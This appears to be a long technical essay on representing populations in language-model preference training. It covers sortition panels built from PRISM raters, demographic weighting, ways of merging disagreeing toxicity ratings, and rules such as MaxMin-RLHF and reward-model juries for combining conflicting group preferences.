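Sana and colleagues applied this lottery to PRISM. They set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each category to miss its target by a tenth. The largest panel they could form from the pool of almost 1,400 people had 145 members. They used the lottery to make two kinds of panel. A *hard panel* is a single draw from the lottery, and training uses only its members' comparisons. A *soft panel* keeps everyone and weights each rater by their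 chance of selection.

In the example with one quota, the soft panel is the same as weighting by population share, because the chances of 6.25% and 25% have the same ratio as the weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The lottery is more useful when a developer must balance many attributes at once.

Sana and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same loss on average. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i$ that rater's mean loss and $k$ the size of the panel. A hard panel $S$ gives each member a weight of $1/k$. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, rater $i$'s loss appears with probability $\pi_i$, so

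$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The last step works because every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the chances add up to $k$. The right side is the soft panel's loss.

### The test against a public constitution

The researchers trained four versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B: one on feedback from the hard panel, one from the soft panel, one from PRISM's own US sample and one from all raters without weights. They kept the original model for comparison. To measure how well each model reflected public values, they used 75 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for which about 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times.

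| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Average number of other models beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

Soft weighting had a very small effect. In direct comparisons, the soft panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time and the US sample's 57.6% of the time.

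The training sets ranked in the same order for smaller models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The soft panel's lead over the unweighted model, measured by the number of other models beaten, rose from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.045 at 3 billion and 0.076 at 8 billion. Sana and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that grows with model size, but three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the largest model comes from a different Llama release.

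The confidence intervals also leave out important uncertainty about how results would vary with another panel or training run, since the main comparison has one of each. They do account for variation in the questions and in GPT-5.2's rankings.

Even the small gain from soft weighting may not come from better representation. The soft panel weights raters by their chance of selection and also divides by each rater's number of comparisons, while the unweighted model does neither. A model trained with the division but equal weights would show how much the demographic weighting adds.

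### Why one panel beat the weighting

If the hard and soft panels have the same loss on average, it is strange that the hard panel won so clearly. The soft panel should even be more precise. Its effective sample size is $k^2/\sum_i \pi_i^2$, and because no probability $\pi_i$ exceeds 1, $\sum_i \pi_i^2$ can't exceed $\sum_i \pi_i = k$. The soft panel is therefore at least as informative as 145 equally weighted raters, and usually more so.

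Sana and colleagues suggest that the hard panel beat PRISM's US sample because LEXIMIN protects rare combinations of attributes and treats similar people equally. But the soft panel uses the same chances of selection and did worse than the US sample, so those properties probably don't explain the hard panel's success.

Repetition is a more likely explanation. The researchers trained every model for 3,538 steps, enough to go through the full dataset twice, the US sample about 12 times and the hard panel about 20 times. Among the trained models, those that went through their data more times ranked higher. A model that sees the same comparisons 20 times may learn more about how a chatbot should answer, whoever made the comparisons. That appears to help on the test, since the model without preference training came last.

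Training on the smaller datasets changed the models' parameters more, so the researchers retrained both models with fewer steps until the changes were about as large as those from the full dataset. The hard panel still came first, and its lead over the US sample fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. This is good evidence that the total size of the change doesn't explain the result. It doesn't rule out repetition as an explanation, because even the shorter training went through the hard panel's comparisons about 12 times and the US sample's about 7 times.

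The researchers may also have drawn a lucky panel. A result that holds on average is weak evidence about a single panel of 145 people, and Kirk and colleagues found that almost any of the top ten models could come first depending on which 100 PRISM participants were sampled. The proof also compares the losses of a fixed model, not the models that training produces. Tuning with β = 0.1, as in this study, enlarges small differences between panels.

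The soft panel's training may also have weakened the effect of its rater weights. At each step, the researchers took a weighted average over about 33 comparisons, dividing by their total weight. When a batch contained only low-weight raters, this division gave it as much influence as any other batch. Low-weight raters therefore got somewhat more influence than the formula assigns them, which would have pulled the soft panel toward the unweighted model.

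More training runs could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could draw ten panels from the lottery and ten random groups of 145 raters, then train a model on each for the same number of steps. If the random groups did about as well as the panels, repetition or the small number of raters would be the likely cause. If the lottery panels did reliably better, that would be much stronger evidence for sortition than the current result.

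The test may also be a poor measure of US opinion. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, yet the panel did better than a sample chosen to represent Americans. Perhaps religion and education matter more than country for these principles, or perhaps the principles are general enough that most people everywhere would accept them. The public group behind the principles was broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, but of these four the panel's quotas covered only age and gender. *Collective Constitutional AI* also reports several subjective decisions in turning people's statements into principles. GPT-5.2 then determined what following each principle meant, and no human judges checked the ranking.

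### Whether demographics stand in for views

A panel can match a population's age, religion and education without matching its opinions, because members of the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

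A person's background is also a weak predictor of their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports on language models trained to predict how individuals would rate a text. For people who weren't in the training data, adding their demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, income, education and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

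Weighting can still change what a model learns when people within each group disagree a great deal, because only the groups' averages need to differ. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A. Two people from the same group agree only 52% of the time, and in a pool with equal numbers from each group, membership explains 4% of the variation in individual answers. Yet reducing the first group's share of the pool from 80% to 50% lowers the pool's preference for A from 56% to 50%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favors neither answer, the tuned model would then give A 50% of the time instead of 92%.

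So weak predictions don't rule out weighting, but they mean its value has to be checked topic by topic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, concludes that group membership influences ratings mainly on socially sensitive tasks. It often explains little on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Its influence can vary even among subjects that sound sensitive. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds a strong link between demographics and ratings in a large toxicity dataset, but a weak one in ratings of conversational safety.

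The relevant attribute also varies by dataset. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that places raters with similar ratings close together on a map. In a hate speech dataset, White and non-White raters occupy different regions. In a toxicity dataset, raters who consider religion important form the clearest cluster. Such maps show which attributes are worth investigating, but not how much reweighting the raters would change a model.

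Sana and colleagues' seven attributes don't include political views, so their panel could match US adults on every quota and still be much more liberal or conservative than the population. When a trustworthy national survey has asked about a disputed question, a developer can ask raters the same question and weight them so that their answers match the survey's results. The developer then doesn't have to use age or religion as a substitute for an opinion it can measure. Raters who know how their answers will be used have a reason to misreport their views, so it is safer to ask before explaining the weights.

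### Choosing the population

A company has to decide whom its model should represent, because no formula for the weights can determine that. It could choose the adults of the country where it is based, its paying users, or everyone the model might affect. These choices lead to different results even within PRISM. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than in the overall ranking of the 21 models, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Some of this variation is noise from small regional samples, but probably not all of it.

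Leaving the ratings unweighted still means choosing a population, namely the people who saw the job advert, passed the screening and had time to rate. Sana and colleagues' choice of US adults is open to criticism, but critics can see it and argue for a different population. When a developer publishes no target, its choice is harder to challenge.

Before defending their choice of population, developers can check how much it matters by repeating the reward-model comparison described earlier with weights for two or three plausible populations. If the same answers score highest each time, the choice makes little practical difference for those prompts. Developers need to explain the choice publicly for prompts where the highest-scoring answer changes.

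Even when the weights match the right population, the resulting model won't suit everyone in it. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models that answered the opening prompt. Proportional weights also give small groups little influence, even on questions where they bear most of the harm. Some rules for combining groups' feedback protect the worst-off group instead, but these rules need a separate justification.

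### Weights on people are also weights on topics

When raters write their own prompts, changing their weights also changes which topics the model learns about. In PRISM, where participants chose their own topics, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and participants in the US raised abortion more often than those in any other region.

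Suppose older raters make up 20% of a pool's total weight, and a developer doubles this to 40% to match the population. Suppose also that 10% of older raters' comparisons concern elections, but only 2% of younger raters' do, and that comparisons within each age group have equal weight. The change then raises the share of total weight on election comparisons from 3.6% to 5.2%, and older raters' share of that election weight from about 56% to 77%.

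| Measure | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Older raters' share of the whole dataset | 20% | 40% |
| Elections as a share of the whole dataset | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Older raters' share of comparisons about elections | 56% | 77% |

The dataset now contains more about elections. Older raters have 40% of the influence overall, but more than three quarters of it on that subject.

The extra attention to elections may be welcome, since users choose what to ask a chatbot, and a group that cares about elections arguably should have more say over how much training covers them. It is harder to defend giving that group 77% of the influence over what the model learns to favor on the subject. The developer can separate a topic's weight from each group's influence within it by first deciding how much each topic should count, then matching the population within each topic. The drawback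 is the small samples described earlier, since a group that rarely raises a topic may have only two or three members whose ratings make up its entire share.

The problem seems moderate in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% came from a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would give. One cluster, about whether God exists, included prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. The researchers told participants to discuss values and controversies in four of their six conversations, so ordinary users might divide more sharply by topic.

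A developer who is still collecting data can avoid the problem by having all groups rate the same prompts, as Ali and colleagues did. The prompts can come from a mixture of people so that no single group decides the topics. Each group's share of the ratings is then the same on every topic, and any remaining difference between the groups comes from how they judged the answers.

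## Disagreement on one item: vote, average or keep every rating

When several people rate the same response, they often disagree. The developer must either merge their ratings into one label or train on all of them. Merging can cancel the effect of carefully chosen rater weights, and some ways of merging remove a minority's view from the data altogether.

### Five ways to treat five ratings

Suppose five people say how far they agree that a response is toxic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three answer 1 and two answer 5.

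| Method | What enters training | What survives of the two 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label: 1 | Nothing |
| Mean | One label: 2.6, or 3 after rounding | A higher score, but no sign that anyone disagreed |
| One rating at random | One label: 1 (60% chance) or 5 (40% chance) | All or nothing on this item, but a 40% share over many similar items |
| Unanimous items only | Nothing | Nothing |
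| Every rating kept | Five labels: 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | Both ratings and the size of the split |

If five people's ratings have a rounded mean of "neutral" but none of them chose "neutral", the result looks the same as if all five had. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes using a single label per item as the more common approach, and some form of majority vote as a standard way to choose that label.

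Under majority vote, rater weights also have no effect on the label until they change which answer wins. If the two people who answered 5 belong to a group that the pool underrepresents, the developer might give each of them a weight of 1.4. They then have 2.8 votes against 3, and the label is still 1. At a weight of 1.6 they have 3.2 votes, and the label becomes 5. If the developer keeps every rating instead, their share of the item rises from 40% without weighting to 48% at a weight of 1.4 and 52% at 1.6.

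If the developer keeps every rating, an item with ten ratings counts twice as much as an item with five. The developer can correct this by dividing each item's loss by its number of ratings, which is the same as training on the *label distribution*, the fraction of raters who chose each answer. Researchers also call this a soft label. If three of five raters prefer response A to response B, the loss is still lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance of choosing A. With the majority's label alone, the loss keeps falling as the predicted chance rises, so training pushes the prediction toward 100%. Where raters can declare a tie, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts it as half a vote for each response.

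The choice matters less when a reward model learns numerical scores by minimizing squared error. For the five toxicity ratings $x_i$ and a predicted score $r$,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_i (r-x_i)^2 = (r-2.6)^2 + 3.84$$

The 3.84 measures how far apart the raters are, but it doesn't depend on $r$. The model therefore learns 2.6 whether the developer keeps the five ratings or averages them first without rounding.

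### An experiment on toxicity

In their third experiment, Ali and colleagues compared all five methods on the 5,475 US and German toxicity ratings described earlier, which cover 1,761 responses at about three ratings each. Raters differed on about 85% of items, though this counts a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement. The researchers built one dataset with each method, then trained and scored the same seven models as in their first experiment. The label counts below follow from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

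| Method | Labels before forming pairs | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Mean, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating per item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating lowered toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses it. All seven starting models were "uncensored" or similar variants, so there was more toxicity to remove than in an ordinary chatbot.

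### Whether the amount of data explains the result

The methods left very different amounts of data. Ali and colleagues gave each demographic group the same number of ratings in their first experiment but describe no such control in the third. The poor result for unanimous items could be due entirely to how few there were. Those items may also be the obvious cases, from which a model learns little.

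Averaging did much better than majority vote even though both methods produce one label per item, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. Keeping every rating tripled the number of labels but improved the result by only 0.013 over averaging, and the researchers describe these two methods as comparable.

A better explanation is the number of ratings that influence each label. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three who each give a different answer. The researchers broke these ties at random. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes the same problem in a dataset with two expert raters per item. The experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so an arbitrary rule decided the "majority" on about half the items.

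For example, one response might get toxicity ratings of 1, 3 and 4, and another 2, 4 and 5. The averages rank the second as more toxic. Under majority vote, each response has a three-way tie, which is broken by picking one of its ratings at random. Of the nine possible combinations, six rank the second response as more toxic, two rank the first as more toxic and one is a tie. Averaging or training on all the ratings removes much of this noise.

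This would also explain why majority vote and random selection had similar results. Over many items, random selection keeps minority views in proportion, while majority vote removes them wherever there is a clear majority. If dissenting ratings carried special information about safety, random selection should have done better than majority vote with the same number of labels, but it did slightly worse. The experiment therefore supports using more of the ratings, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from the dissenting ones.

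In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on small photos, each labeled by about 50 people. To hold the number of examples fixed, every version used each photo once per pass through the data, with one label. Error in predicting people's votes was 0.728 when that label was always the majority choice and 0.505 when a new vote was drawn on each pass. The advantage shrank when the model saw fewer different votes. In a separate set of runs, error was 0.503 with a new vote on every pass and 0.669 when each drawn vote was kept for 50 passes. The classifiers were recognizing animals and vehicles, so these results may not carry over to judging opinions.

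A similar control would be easy to add to the toxicity experiment. A developer could keep all the ratings for a random third of the items, which gives about as many labels as majority vote on the full set, and train both models for the same number of steps.

### Lower toxicity is not better representation

Even a large fall in toxicity is weak evidence that a model reflects its raters' views. In the first experiment by Ali and colleagues, models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's. A developer who measured representation by toxicity would therefore conclude that discarding the men's ratings is the best way to represent everyone.

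To measure representation, the developer has to compare the model with the raters' own judgments. The developer can hold back some ratings from training and check whether the reward model predicts a 60% preference where raters split three to two. The developer can also ask people on both sides of a disagreement to rate the finished model's answers.

### How many points the rating scale has

In their second experiment, Ali and colleagues used the same toxicity ratings and kept all of them, but changed the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on the five-point scale, 0.225 on the three-point scale (disagree, neutral, agree) and 0.198 on the two-point scale. The difference between the five-point and two-point scales was statistically significant (p = 0.0141). The researchers call the difference between the five-point and three-point scales marginal, but they report almost the same p-value (0.0140),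 so one of these p-values may be a misprint.

Everyone in the study rated on a five-point scale. The researchers then created the shorter scales by merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. Each training pair needed one response rated higher than the other, so merging categories probably left fewer usable pairs. If all five ratings were equally common, two randomly chosen ratings would differ 80% of the time on the five-point scale and 64% on the three-point scale. On the two-point scale, only 32% of the original pairs would remain and still differ.

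The result is a good reason to keep the detail that raters have already given. It is weaker evidence about which scale to offer them, because someone who chose "neutral" might have given a useful answer if the only choices had been yes and no. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may change what the ratings mean and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly. The personal scoring habits discussed earlier, such as avoiding extreme scores, can also affect ratings more on a finer scale.

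### Training on label distributions

More evidence about label distributions comes from classifiers than from chatbots. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to judge politeness, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and recognize ambiguous photos. For each task, they used the same items with either the majority label or the full distribution of labels. Training on the full distribution raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and left it about the same on the other two.

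The classifiers trained on distributions also matched people's disagreements better on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence from the raters' answers fell by 32% on average. In their results, however, it fell by 32% for the photos but only 13% and 16% for the two text tasks, sentences and politeness, which is an average of about 20%.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) finds less benefit for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Training on label distributions or on individual raters' labels made no detectable difference to classification performance in any of 16 comparisons. It had more effect on which predictions matched the raters than on how closely they matched overall. The models trained on distributions also ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones in predicted disagreement, so they had learned little about where people disagree.

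Reward models have a similar problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained them on either the majority label or every rater's label. One of the two datasets was MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. For pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, keeping every label lowered the predicted chance of the favored response from 79% to 67%. But with either method, the models favored one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Keeping every label seems to have made the models less confident on all pairs, not just those where raters disagreed.

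With only a few ratings per pair, a model may not be able to identify from the text which pairs people disagree on. A single score per response also can't record how much raters disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict a range of scores for each response. This made it better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from those they agreed on, an improvement of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

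An accurate reward model still wouldn't protect the minority during tuning. If it correctly predicts that 60% prefer A, a policy with β = 0.1 and even starting odds produces A 98% of the time, as calculated earlier. DPO has the same problem. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that when DPO trained on mixed preferences, the score gap in favor of the majority's choices grew, while the gap for the minority's choices was negative and became more so. When people want opposite answers on the same pair, one side's gap must shrink as the other's grows, because each is the negative of the other. The minority's labels only limit how far the majority's gap should grow.

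Giving every rating equal weight isn't always best for general quality, either. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates which MultiPref raters are reliable and gives the others less weight. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised two models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality scored by an AI judge, from 36.7 to 41.1 and from 28.8 to 31.8. The test doesn't measure whether the raters given less weight were careless or just had unusual tastes.

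Developers can also keep a single label and use the vote split to decide how strongly to train on it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin $m$ from the score gap:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, so a three-to-two vote gets 0.2. The model therefore has to separate the two responses further when people agree. The correlation with people's estimated preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers but hardly changed on prompts with one right answer. The test had only 150 pairs and three human raters, and a language model simulated the training votes, so these results aren't evidence about real minorities.

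### Which method suits which question

A vote, preferably one that gives accurate raters more weight, is reasonable for a factual question such as the correct dose of a medicine. Unanimous items make good test questions for new raters once someone has checked the answers. Training only on unanimous items is hard to justify for opinions, since it removes every contested question.

Averages suit matters of degree, such as how clear or how formal an answer is. The developer should keep the decimals and record the spread, because a mean of 3 can come from five indifferent raters or from two opposed camps. Many disagreements in preference data are about style. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of the answer played a part in 38% to 44% of the disagreements they examined, and errors in 14% to 24%. If both answers are acceptable, the majority's choice shows only which one more people like.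 *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related question of what a combined label measures in such cases.

On contested moral and political questions, keeping every rating is the best default. The developer should divide each item's loss by its number of ratings and apply the rater weights before merging anything. Responses to greetings and other small talk are an exception, because many of those ratings reflect no real preference. The developer should also check the reward model's predictions on contested items, since keeping every rating doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the disagreement.

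If the budget allows only one rating per item, the developer can draw a rater at random from the target population for each one. This preserves each group's share across the dataset and covers more items for the same money, but it leaves no way to measure disagreement on any single item. *Whose Gold?* points out that PRISM has this limitation because only one participant rated each conversation. Having several people rate a small random sample of the items would show how much disagreement the single ratings miss.

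## Combining groups with conflicting preferences

Keeping every rating shows how far people disagree, but the model still has to give each user an answer. When groups want different answers, the developer needs a rule for combining their preferences into one policy. Different rules can select different answers from the same ratings and weights.

### One example under six rules

This example reuses the three responses about assisted dying: A argues for permitting it, B sets out both sides, and C argues for prohibiting it. The population is 70% secular and 30% religious, and within each group, everyone gets the same reward from a given response.

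| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular (70%) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Religious (30%) | 0 | 6 | 10 |

B is nobody's favorite, but both groups like it fairly well. The next table shows which response each rule selects if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model and raters always choose the response they value more.

| Rule | What it looks for | Pick | When the pick changes |
|---|---|---|---|
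| Weighted average | Highest average reward | A | B if the secular share is between 40% and 60%, C if it is below 40% |
| Ordinary reward model | Highest average win rate (Borda count) | A | C if the secular share is below 50% |
| MaxMin | Highest reward for the worst-off group | B | Never |
| Distributional reward model, cautious setting | Highest reward that 99% of people reach | B | A if the religious share is below 1%, C if the secular share is |
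| Jury of reward models | Winner of a vote | A | C if the secular share is below 50% |
| Maximal lottery | A mix of responses that no other mix beats in a vote | A | C if the secular share is below 50% |

### Averaging the groups' rewards

The weighted average selects the response $y$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_g s_g\, r_g(y)$$

where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share and $r_g(y)$ is its reward. At 70% secular, A scores 7, B scores 6 and C scores 3. At 55%, A scores 5.5 and B wins. Large groups gain from this rule, and so do small groups with a lot at stake.

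Ordinary training on pooled comparisons uses the same shares but gives a different result, because it ranks responses by win rate. A wins 70% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 30%. B's win rate is 50% whatever the shares are, since one group prefers it to C and the other prefers it to A. B, the compromise, therefore never ranks first, even at a 55% secular share, where it has the highest average reward.

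A developer who wants the true average could train one reward model per group and average their scores. Comparisons determine a group's scores only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which response wins, since adding 5 to all of a group's scores raises every response's average equally. The scale of a group's scores matters more, because doubling the religious group's scores to 0, 12 and 20 raises B's average to 7.8 and makes it the winner, just as giving that group extra weight would.

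When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the size of the gaps between a group's scores partly reflects how much its members agree. If 60% of them prefer one response to another, the fitted score gap is 0.41. If 95% do, it is 2.94. A united group with mild preferences can therefore outweigh a divided group with strong ones. Dividing each group's scores by their spread would remove this advantage, but it would also treat every group's preferences as equally strong.

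Some developers avoid choosing population shares by giving every group the same weight, but the result then depends on how they define the groups. In the example, equal weighting puts the secular share at 50% and B wins. If the developer splits secular people into younger and older groups, their combined share rises to two thirds and A wins.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, compared such weightings on a prediction task. They divided countries' populations by age, gender and other attributes, had language models simulate each group's answers to survey questions, and combined the answers in three ways. With one of the four models they tested, the distance from the real survey results was 0.2749 with population weights, 0.2669 with equal weights, and 0.2670 with a scheme meant to favor small groups. That scheme sets each weight in proportion to one minus the group's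 population share, so with dozens of groups it hardly differs from equal weighting.

The differences are small, and they don't show that equal weighting represents a country better. The population weights were approximate, because Wu and colleagues multiplied the shares for each attribute as though age, religion and education were unrelated. They also found larger prediction errors for groups with larger weights, which would make population weighting perform worse even if the weights were accurate.

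### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. It trains a reward model for each group and then tunes the policy to make the lowest group reward as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

With A or C, one group gets nothing. B gives both groups 6, and no mixture of responses gives both groups more, so MaxMin selects B regardless of each group's share of the population. Platforms use bridging scores for a similar purpose, to find contributions that people with different views approve of.

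The rule needs no group weights, but its result depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer divides the population into men and women, and each sex is 70% secular, both groups have average rewards of 7, 6 and 3. MaxMin then selects A. The rule protects a minority only when the developer's division puts people who disagree in different groups. If the developer doesn't know how to divide them that way, an algorithm in the original method can group raters by their choices.

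A very small group can also control the outcome. If a third group, one person in a thousand, gets 10 from C and nothing from A or B, MaxMin now chooses A or C with equal probability. This gives every group an average of 5, which is one point less than before for the other 99.9% of people.

Unlike the average, MaxMin can select a different option if the developer adds a constant to all of one group's scores. If the developer adds 10 to all the religious group's scores, its predicted choices stay the same, but its reward from A becomes 10. A then gives both groups 10, so MaxMin selects it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge that comparisons do not determine this constant. They restrict the form of the reward model so that groups' scores become comparable in their theory. Such a restriction cannot show that a score of 6 means the same to two groups of people.

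### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee and colleagues identify a practical weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which relies on an accurate reward model for the worst-off group. The error in a group's reward model falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a reward model with about ten times the error of one trained on as many comparisons as the whole dataset contains. If that group is the worst-off, MaxMin-RLHF optimizes the policy for a poor estimate of what the group wants.

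A repeat of an experiment from the 2024 work on film reviews simulated a majority that prefers positive reviews and a minority that prefers short ones. The minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's data mainly to learn how much that group cares about each feature. The error then depends on the size of the whole dataset. They tested it with new simulated groups on film reviews and school mathematics. The table gives the minority's average score.

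| Minority share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| MaxMin with the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

SharedRep helped most when the minority was very small, but MaxMin did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The researchers report that SharedRep raised the win rate on mathematics by 9.8 to 20.4 percentage points, but those gains come from the three smallest minority shares. When the minority was 20%, MaxMin's responses beat those of the model trained on true rewards 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for SharedRep. A separate reward model probably works better once a group has enough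 data of its own.

The groups' preferences also overlapped, which made them easier to satisfy together. Both groups in the review task cared about brevity, and both groups in the mathematics task cared about correctness. All the scores and comparisons came from formulas, so these results don't show how the method would handle people who disagree about religion. MaxMin's mathematics score was higher with 1% minority data than with 5%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

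### Scoring a response by its range of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for cases where developers don't know which groups their raters belong to. The simpler version gives each response $y$ a mean $\mu_y$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_y$. If a rater chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

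$$\ell = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap in means, measured against the combined spread, into a probability. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent a population with two opposed camps.

In the example, A is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, while B is always worth 6. A developer who maximizes the mean gets the weighted average again and selects A. A cautious developer can instead maximize a low quantile, such as the reward that 99% of people reach. This reward is 0 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so the developer selects B. The quantile determines how large a group must be to block a response. At 1%, the religious minority can block A if it makes up at least 1% of the population.

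The same model can indicate how much depends on who is asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the variance of the mean rewards across responses with the average variance within a response:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within a response}}$$

For the three responses here, $r^2$ is 0.17, because most of the variation comes from differences between people. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness ratings and 0.77 when trained on harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when trained on both. This drop revealed the mixture without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed.

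Caution also made the reward models less likely to favor harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. All the models in the table learned from both kinds of rating.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
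| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ratings come from real people, but the groups again differ in their instructions rather than their values. A cautious rule suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer should be rejected even if it is very helpful. It works less well for contested questions, where a few percent of raters could block an accurate statement about vaccines and leave the model giving bland answers.

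Learning the rewards from comparisons is also a problem, because comparisons show which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. If everyone valued B at 1 instead of 6, every rater would make the same choices, and the cautious rule would still select B. The secular majority would then give up 9 points each to raise the religious minority's reward by 1.

### Letting a jury of reward models vote

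A jury system keeps a separate reward model for each person and uses a vote to choose each answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes one such system, which first learns a small set of reward functions from many people's comparisons and represents each person by their weights on those functions. A language model then writes several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer has to choose the jurors, the candidate answers to be ranked and the voting rule.

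Only the rankings count, so a juror gains nothing from extreme scores, and the developer doesn't have to make one person's scores comparable with another's. But the vote ignores how much jurors care. A jury of seven secular and three religious members would select A under every common voting rule, even if everyone scored B at 9.9.

The voting rule matters once there are more than two camps. Suppose 40 jurors rank the responses A, B, C and 35 rank them C, B, A. The remaining 25 rank the balanced response, B, first, followed by C and then A.

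- Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with 40 votes.
- Instant-runoff voting eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices. Its 25 votes go to C, which beats A by 60 to 40.
- Copeland's method counts head-to-head wins. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B wins.
- The Borda count also selects B.

Freedman uses instant-runoff voting by default because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. But as the example shows, this method can eliminate a compromise that would have won in a later round.

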